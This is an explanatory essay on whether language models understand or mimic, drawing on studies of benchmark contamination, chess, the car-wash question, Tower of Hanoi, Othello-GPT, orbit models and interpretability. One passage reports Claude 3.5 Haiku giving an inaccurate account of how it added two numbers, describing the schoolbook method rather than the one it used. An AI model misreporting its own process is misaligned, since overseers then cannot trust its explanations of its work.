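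Contamination of a standard exam is harder to measure. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8 percent of 513 questions, a web search returned closely matching text that included the answer. The researchers also reworded 100 questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. On the reworded questions, Qwen3-235B's score fell by 14.6 percentage points and GPT-4o's rose by 0.6. The average loss was 7.0 points in one of the paper's tables and 11.5 in another.

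The researchers report that the models showed signs of having memorised 72.5 percent of the questions on average, for instance by filling in a missing word. But they compare this with random guesses from the whole vocabulary, and anyone who knows biology can fill in many of the missing words in a biology question without having seen it before. The sample is also small. The highest contamination rate, 66.7 percent in philosophy, is six questions out of nine. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how much contamination raises scores, although the web matches show that many test questions are easy to find online.

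A model may also gain little from a test that was in its training data. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made small but increasingly strong changes to programming problems and looked for sudden drops in the performance of eight open models. Many researchers suspect that two popular collections, Defects4J and CVEFixes, have leaked into training data, but the models were not very sensitive to changes in either. Sensitivity scores were below 0.1 on CVEFixes, but up to 0.8 on some other collections. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from the leaked data. Sensitivity can also be low because a model that does badly on the original problems has little accuracy to lose.

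Contamination raises the score on the original problem more than the score on the altered one. A large drop between the two can therefore mean the original score was too high, in which case the altered score is the fairer measure of ability.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

In chess, researchers can estimate how familiar a position is without seeing a model's training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) assembled 500 positions at each of three distances from known play. The most familiar positions each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the next group, they started from the opening position, made ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the last group, they randomly placed both kings and up to ten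 other pieces per side on the board.

They asked each model for the best move and counted how often the move was illegal. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Randomly scattered pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

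Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence. Scattered positions might require harder calculation, which would explain weaker moves. But a bishop moves the same way in every position, so someone who has learned that rule can apply it on a board that looks nothing like a real game.

The study had no human players, so the comparison with people needs some care. The models received each position as a line of text, and a person who had to play from that line without a board would probably make illegal moves too. The researchers also counted answers in invalid notation as illegal, which made up 14.4 percent of Claude's answers across all positions.

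A chess engine scores each move by how much worse it is than the best move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70 percent on familiar positions but by only 6 percent on scattered ones. Marcus would expect this result if the newer model had mainly learned more about familiar cases.

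When the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 centipawns on familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 on scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the ratio of scattered to familiar loss rose from 16 to 25, and their conclusion that reasoning mostly amplifies memorisation depends on using that ratio. But the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287, which suggests more favourably that working through the steps recovers much of what the model couldn't do at once. It still played scattered positions badly, though, despite using five times as many tokens on them.

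### Walk or drive?

The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. That would be good advice for almost any other errand that close, but he needed to bring the car with him.

In February 2026, a version spread on social media that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test for the company Opper, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while the newer GPT-5.2 was never right. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then recommended walking.

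A model can also reach the correct answer, driving, through bad reasoning or because it always favours driving. Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than the drive.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested pairs in which one small edit reverses the right decision. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, replaces an object that is too heavy to carry with one that isn't. They wrote 100 such pairs and measured selectivity,

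*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R,

where *p*_A is how often a model chooses the more demanding option (such as driving) when the hidden constraint applies, and *p*_R is how often it does so after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that always chooses to drive scores 1 − 1 = 0.

| | Chooses it when needed | Chooses it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
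| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human score, and the other nine models scored below it. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters had largely agreed. Models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car. Only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's answers to such questions were correct.

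In seven open models, the researchers also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how the preference for walking changed. The right answer is to drive at any distance, because the car has to be there to be washed. But the preference declined with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted it somewhat towards driving. Six of the models favoured walking until the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away, depending on the model. These models treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the distance.

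Newer models still fail on harder questions of this kind. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated but contain numbers that invite a calculation, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8 percent of cases, up from 44.5 percent for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, up from 41.2 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates don't apply to everyday requests, because the researchers selected wordings on which a strong model had failed. The study was finished by July 2026 and doesn't cover models released since then.

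The failures don't seem to come from missing facts. Wu and colleagues found that models could often state the relevant fact once the distracting task was removed. *BrainBench* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why models averaged 40 percent accuracy on its questions with hidden physical constraints. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0 to 85 percent by telling it to state the situation and the task before answering. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with Sonnet 4.6, the same instructions worked every time on their own and at most 30 percent of the time inside a longer prompt of the kind companies use.

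Even the successes may come partly from prompts making models more cautious. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and selectivity reliably improved in only one of the 12 combinations, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first did not change its accuracy when a constraint applied, but made it more likely to invent one when none did.

### Combining skills and multiplying errors

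All of these problems require a model to combine things it can do separately. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal argue that language models have a general ability to combine skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and derive from the scaling laws that a model ten times larger can combine about twice as many skills equally well.

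Part of their case is simple counting. From 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

No training set contains examples of more than a small fraction of these combinations. If a model succeeds on combinations drawn at random, most of its successes can't be the result of having seen those combinations in training.

For *Skill-Mix* (2023), Arora, Goyal and others drew skills at random from a list of about a hundred, added a random topic, and asked models for a short text on that topic that showed all the skills. A model might have to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, some spatial reasoning and an example of self-serving bias. GPT-4 sometimes succeeded with five skills, which is good evidence that it was doing more than repeating its training data.

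But Marcus's account already allows for new combinations of familiar features. A sentence can also contain a metaphor and a bias that don't affect each other much, whereas each step in a long calculation depends on the result of the one before.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied such calculations in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time, and did far worse with longer numbers. The researchers found that models often succeeded by matching parts of a calculation to ones in their training data. They also argued that longer calculations are more likely to fail. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer, then a calculation of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. With 99 percent accuracy per step, a 100-step calculation succeeds about 37 percent of the time,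 and a 1,000-step calculation almost never does.

The argument fails if the model can find and repair its mistakes. If a check catches 90 percent of the errors and the model redoes those steps, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90 percent. A majority vote among three independent attempts at every step would instead raise that chance to about 97 percent. People also get through long calculations by correcting their mistakes, since few of us can do 100 steps of arithmetic without a slip.

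Errors can be corrected only if a check detects them and the steps can be undone. Programming with tests usually meets both conditions, but a car that has driven into a flood can't go back a step. Voting among repeated answers doesn't always help either. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the most common answers were wrong on the versions of the Alice problem where models did badly, so voting would have produced a wrong answer. Voting would also have failed for the 33 models that told people to walk to the car wash ten times out of ten.

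### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about long calculations concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on steadily larger versions of four kinds of puzzle. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255.

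Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Marcus recounts in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved fewer than 80 percent of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs. Giving the models the solution procedure didn't help. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left.

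Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote partly as a joke, with Claude listed as a co-author. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. He is right about this, so those puzzles should not count as evidence.

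Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write down all the moves, but that can't explain the failure at eight discs. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 255 moves required take about 2,600 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 tokens becomes a problem only at about 13 discs. When he asked models to write a program that generates the moves rather than list them, they did. But such programs are in many textbooks, so writing one doesn't show that a model could carry out the procedure itself.

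Compounding errors don't explain the collapse either. If a model completes 127 moves 80 percent of the time and its error rate per move stays the same, it should complete 255 moves about 64 percent of the time (0.8^(255/127)). A fall to nearly zero means the model either became much less accurate per move or stopped trying to write out the whole solution. The final scores don't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for what a model can do.

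### Progress or patching?

When a newer model passes a test that an older one failed, people disagree about what has changed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed an example in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022). Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 answered absurdly, and GPT-3 got many of them right. Marcus then published questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve most of those as well, and saw no reason for the pattern to stop.

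Marcus replied that success on published examples is poor evidence because developers can train on them. He expected the same kinds of mistakes to return whenever somebody changed the details. Alexander answered that if each generation of models makes fewer such mistakes, and critics need increasingly strange questions to find them, then the models are improving in the ordinary sense.

Alexander was right about most of the particular questions, but the wider disagreement depends on how far each improvement extends to similar problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement on the Alice problem extended to Bob but not to a problem with both children. In July 2026, five months after the car-wash question went viral, the models that Li and colleagues tested still answered correctly only 46 percent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Anyone who understood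 the first question would get the second one right, so the evidence favours Marcus for this kind of problem.

The results support Alexander's view of hidden constraints in general. Li and colleagues finalised their pairs before showing them to any model, so no developer could have trained on them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the human raters. Some of its success may come from training on similar questions, but a patch that works in both directions on a hundred new scenarios is hard to distinguish from learning.

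### How often people fail

People make these mistakes too. When the company Rapidata put the car-wash question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, only 71.5 percent chose to drive, about the same as GPT-5. Many of the others probably answered in a hurry, since almost all adults know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. One wrong answer from a model likewise isn't enough to show that it lacks the relevant understanding.

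Marcus accepts a similar objection to the Apple study, that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He replies that we build computers to be more reliable than people at such tasks, and that people often fail because their memory is limited, an excuse that doesn't apply to a machine with gigabytes of it. This is a fair criticism of a product, but it's a different argument from the one about transfer. If a person can understand the puzzle and still lose track after 100 moves, a model's failure at the same point doesn't show that it never learned the rule.

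The human results also depend heavily on who takes the test. The trained, hourly paid people who rated the scenarios for Li and colleagues chose the demanding option in 96 percent of the cases that required it. The questions were different, so this isn't a direct comparison with the 71.5 percent. But careful readers are a better stand-in for experts at work than strangers pressing one of two buttons, and most of the models still do worse than careful readers.

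## Internal models, and how to tell understanding from mimicry

A model that does as well as careful readers on a hundred new everyday scenarios might have learned how errands work, or it might have picked up many narrow habits that happen to cover those scenarios. The difference matters a great deal for rare cases. Here, a system understands a domain if it has an internal model of how the domain works that gives right answers when the details change. A mimic gives an expert's answers on familiar cases without such a model. The two would differ on some scenario outside the test, but nobody can test every scenario, so researchers have also tried to find out how models arrive at their answers.

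### A machine that stores every conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, makes the best-known argument that behaviour can't settle the matter. Block criticises the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He imagines a machine that works as follows.

1. Its programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
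2. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and record them on tape.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out that string's next sentence.
4. The judge replies, and the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far.

This machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He rules out only some processes, such as looking up stored replies, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

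Block considers the objection that the list would be too long. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated how much information space and time can physically store and transmit. He concludes in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

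Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is fair for his purposes, but Shieber's result is more useful for judging real systems. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, far too little to store a table of all conversations. If it answers sensibly across a wide range of them, it must be using regularities in language and in the world.

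The calculation doesn't show which regularities these are. Block suggests that a more practical machine might combine a small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like that of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might print a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. A hybrid like this would fit in two terabytes, and it is close to what Marcus thinks language models are. It would do well on common questions and badly on rare ones.

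*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. A hospital or taxi company deciding whether to rely on a system doesn't need to settle that dispute. It has reason to care about internal processes either way, because they are evidence of what the system will do in untested cases.

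### Decoding a board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for an internal model in a small network they called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change several squares.

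The researchers trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as F4 or C5, with no board, colours or rules, so it had to learn which squares were next to each other. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 percent. So the network hadn't stored whole games. But it could still have relied on patterns in the lists of moves, without keeping track of the board.

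They tested this with a probe, a small separate network that learns to read information from a larger network's activations (the numbers its layers produce as they process an input). The probe classified each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer it misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent for the same kind of probe attached to an untrained copy of the network. This comparison is needed because a powerful probe might work out the board from the moves by itself.

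A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations and checked how the predicted moves changed. To change a white disc on E6 to a black one, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at every later layer, since those layers also draw on activations that still reflect the real board. Then they let the network finish its calculation.

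If *N* moves were legal on the altered board, the researchers took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its predictions without the edit were judged against the same altered board. The network was evidently using the encoded board to choose its moves.

The researchers also edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game could produce, and which therefore could not have occurred in the training data. The network's moves were still almost always legal on these boards, with an average error of 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. Language models did much worse on randomly scattered chess pieces, but Othello-GPT had trained on 20 million games of Othello alone, which is simpler than chess, and the edit supplied the strange position so the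 network didn't have to work it out.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe. Simple linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong about more than 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works well if it classifies squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. They could then change the board represented in the network by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This encoding makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". The earlier linear probes failed because they used the wrong categories, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent something.

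*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the editing experiments confirm that the encoded board causes the network's predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats Othello-GPT as a strong example of a model that tracks a changing situation. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the decoded board applies only to the game the network was trained on, and does not include the mechanism that generates the moves. The network's success on impossible boards partly answers the objection about mechanism, since it must have applied something like the rules to them, but does not answer the objection about a single game.

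### Valid turns on an impossible map

A model can encode its current state and still understand the domain poorly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into lists of directions, such as east and then north. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next direction. The models proposed a valid turn nearly 100 percent of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location.

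The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied. It looked little like Manhattan, with flyovers and streets that ran in physically impossible directions. When the researchers introduced detours, the models' route planning broke down. The models seem to have learned to complete familiar kinds of route, whereas a driver who knows the streets can find another way around a closed road.

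A model can score nearly 100 percent on valid turns with such a bad map because most mistakes about the map don't affect the next turn. Vafa and colleagues explain this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

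The researchers therefore looked at longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow exactly the same onward journeys, so the researchers checked whether a model treated the routes alike. Different corners should allow different journeys, though the difference may appear only after several turns. For each pair of corners, they found the shortest sequences that are possible from only one of them, and measured how many of these the model also accepted from only that corner. The taxi models did badly on these tests, and so did models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles.

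Because detours are uncommon, a taxi model could complete a large number of normal trips before anyone noticed that its map was wrong.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a model can do with its knowledge on a new task. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, it predicted the positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (an *R*² of 1 means the predictions match the true values exactly).

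Kepler could also predict the positions of planets very accurately, using the fact that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and apply to many other things. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when several fit the data. If a model has learned how a domain works, its predictions from a few examples should reflect that.

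The probe doesn't read activations. It retrains copies of the model on new tasks, in four steps.

1. The researchers choose a world model to test for, such as the board in Othello, or the relative positions, relative velocities and masses in a solar system. They call each possible arrangement a state.
2. They create many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state. In Othello, they give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that two different lists of moves leading to the same board get the same label.
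3. They retrain a fresh copy of the model on each data set.
4. They compare the copies' answers on inputs that were not in the small data sets.

Writing *φ*(*x*) for the state that input *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) for the retrained model's answer, the probe measures

respecting state = Pr(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′)).

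We need to measure both whether a model answers consistently when the state is the same and whether it distinguishes between different states, because a model that always answers 0 is perfectly consistent but distinguishes nothing. For the orbits, where the answers are numbers, the researchers used a continuous version of these measures. The retrained models often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

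Vafa and colleagues also retrained the orbit model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The true law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The software found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was feasible, since a simple program given the true states predicted forces well enough for the same software to find Newton's law every time.

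In Othello, a transformer whose top move was legal 99.9 percent of the time scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing between states, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers retrained pretrained networks to reconstruct the board, many of the incorrect reconstructions still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The researchers think the models keep enough information about the board to choose a legal move, and tend to group together boards that allow the same moves.

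These results may be compatible with Li and colleagues' decoded board, despite the apparent conflict. A network's activations can contain a nearly complete board even if the network, given only 100 examples of a new task, relies on whatever information is easiest to use. The scores also depend on the number of examples. Increasing it from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's score for respecting state from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing state from 0.36 to 0.85.

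In another experiment in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to answer new questions about the Othello board, such as which colour has more discs. On that question, the transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch. It also did better on two other questions. The transformer had therefore learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, and this transferred to new tasks, even though it scored poorly on the inductive-bias probe.

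The researchers also ran a small test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with ten true force values per system, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models can state Newton's law. But the instructions called the values "outcomes" without saying they were forces, so the models also had to infer what they were predicting. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the test is weak evidence about newer models.

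### How a network can learn the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit model had failed and got a transformer to represent forces. They found that the original data format had made the task needlessly hard. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. It learned their positions from examples, but only roughly (*R*² of about 0.86 for a linear readout of position). This made it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces that depend on the inverse square of distance.

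This is a version of the long-tail problem with rare facts, because each bin appears less often when the bins are finer. In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map was roughly proportional to *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally accurate map (2^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 2.2).

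They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added some noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. The network then predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did. When it was given 100 past positions, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9).

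When the researchers let the network see only two positions, the result was reversed. The probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. We can see why from the equation of motion. For a short time step Δ*t*,

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (Δ*t*)² *GM* **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³,

where **r** is the planet's position and *GM* is the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions can't trace out an ellipse, so it has to calculate the pull.

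This shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's force from orbits. But the network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone would favour Kepler's method. That weakens the argument that a system trained to predict Brahe's next entry would be pushed towards the laws of motion. It may be pushed towards any method that predicts the entries well, including methods that don't work for anything else.

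The researchers call the restriction to two positions a minimal assumption, since it only says that the future depends on the recent past. A physicist would naturally make it, but they chose two because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two positions, so Marcus could reasonably say that people supplied part of the structure. Their simulations also kept *GM* fixed, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass, which was part of the earlier test. They used only linear probes to look for the force. They speculate that a network with a Newtonian model would cope better with situations outside its training data, but they didn't test this.

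### Looking inside large language models

Othello-GPT and the orbit models each learned a single domain whose rules are known. Large language models learn thousands of domains at once, and most of those domains have no known rules to compare a model's internal workings with, so the evidence about what internal models they form is more piecemeal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers. They approximated parts of the model with units called features, each of which responds to something recognisable, and mapped which features affected which others. To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of features to estimate the sum and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, then combined the two results to get 95.

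This method combines memory and calculation. The model stores results for pairs of final digits, but only 100 such pairs are needed to cover the last digit of every possible sum. The researchers found the same features active in quite different text, such as when the model predicted a journal's publication year from its volume number, which is good evidence of transfer within the model. The model got the sum right, but when the researchers asked how it had done it, it described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the one, rather than the method it had used.

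The researchers also found that the model planned ahead when writing rhymed verse. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. As with the edited Othello board, the change in the output is evidence that the model was using the features. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with this method, so we can't assume the rest of the model's behaviour is as orderly.

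Another approach is to trace answers back to the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they usually didn't contain the answer but tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for instance with a formula or code. The same documents also tended to influence answers to other problems of the same kind.

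This suggests that the models learned a method from examples and applied it to new numbers, rather than just retrieving stored answers. That fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a model's recall of a fact depends on documents that state it. But the five million documents are a small part of the models' training data, and the rest may have contained some of the answers. The result also doesn't show what a model does when no document describes the method.

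Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can pass the tests we use for people without understanding the concept being tested. A few well-chosen questions, which they call keystone questions, can show whether a student understands a concept, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may answer all the keystone questions correctly and still fail to use the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built.

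In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models gave correct definitions about 94 percent of the time. The researchers' "potemkin rate", which reflects how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classifying examples, and 0.40 both for writing new examples and for editing existing ones.

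The classification rate of 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27 percent of the time, not 55, because the scale sets guessing between two options at 1. People who can define a concept also sometimes misapply it, and the argument depends on people doing so much less often than the models. The models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also old by now. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a correct explanation of a concept as proof that a model can apply it, particularly since textbooks contain many definitions and far fewer worked examples of unusual cases.

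### Understanding in degrees

A model may understand a domain only in part. Whether it still gives right answers when the details of a problem change depends on which details change. A Keplerian model of orbits does more than mimic, since it gives right answers for planets it has never encountered, but it can't be used to calculate the force on a planet. Othello-GPT can find legal moves from board positions that can't occur in a real game, but nobody would expect it to find legal moves in chess.

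Understanding can also decline gradually as a domain gets more complicated. Vafa and colleagues tested networks that followed a marker as it moved left and right along a short line. When the line had two positions, the networks had a strong inductive bias towards the true state. The bias weakened as the number of positions rose to five, even though every network's top prediction on the five-position line was a legal move 100 percent of the time.

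People have partial understanding as well. Many drivers can't explain how a gearbox works, and they manage until something unusual goes wrong with it. So evidence of an internal model in one domain is only weak evidence of one in another. We learn more by using several tests in the same domain, because each has different weaknesses.

| Test | If the model understands | If it mimics | How the test can mislead |
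|---|---|---|---|
| Altered details | Accuracy holds, and the answer changes when it should | Accuracy drops, or the usual answer comes back | The new version may be harder for people too, or developers may have trained on similar changes |
| Explanation matched with use | It applies the concepts that it defines correctly | It defines a concept well and misapplies it | People also misapply concepts, and a model may use a good method that it describes wrongly |
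| Causal intervention | Editing the encoded state changes the output as the rules require | The edit has no effect, or a haphazard one | Researchers may look for the wrong encoding, and a success covers only the part they edited |
| Transfer to a related task | Earlier training helps considerably with new questions about the domain | Earlier training helps little | Retraining may fail to reach knowledge that is there, and an awkward data format can hide it |
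| Learning from few examples | It settles on a rule that also works on new cases | It fits the examples with a rule that fails elsewhere | The examples may allow several sensible rules, or the model may have met the rule before |

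## Puzzles and games with unfamiliar rules

Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it still didn't learn a law it could use for anything else. People usually have to work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from a handful of examples or a few minutes of play. Since 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet has built ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), a series of tests of this ability.

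### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, puts this more simply as how quickly you can learn new skills. Leaving out some details, Chollet's formula is

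intelligence = average over tasks of [*GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)],

where *P* is the relevant knowledge a system starts with and *E* is the relevant information it gets from practice. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that its training didn't already contain.

Chollet divides by knowledge and practice because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill by supplying more of both. A chess program given enough recorded games and hand-written advice can play very well, but we learn little from this about how it would do at an unfamiliar game. For the same reason, he wants to test systems on tasks that are new to both the systems and their developers. Developers who know the task can build their own understanding of it into the system, so the score partly reflects the developers' intelligence.

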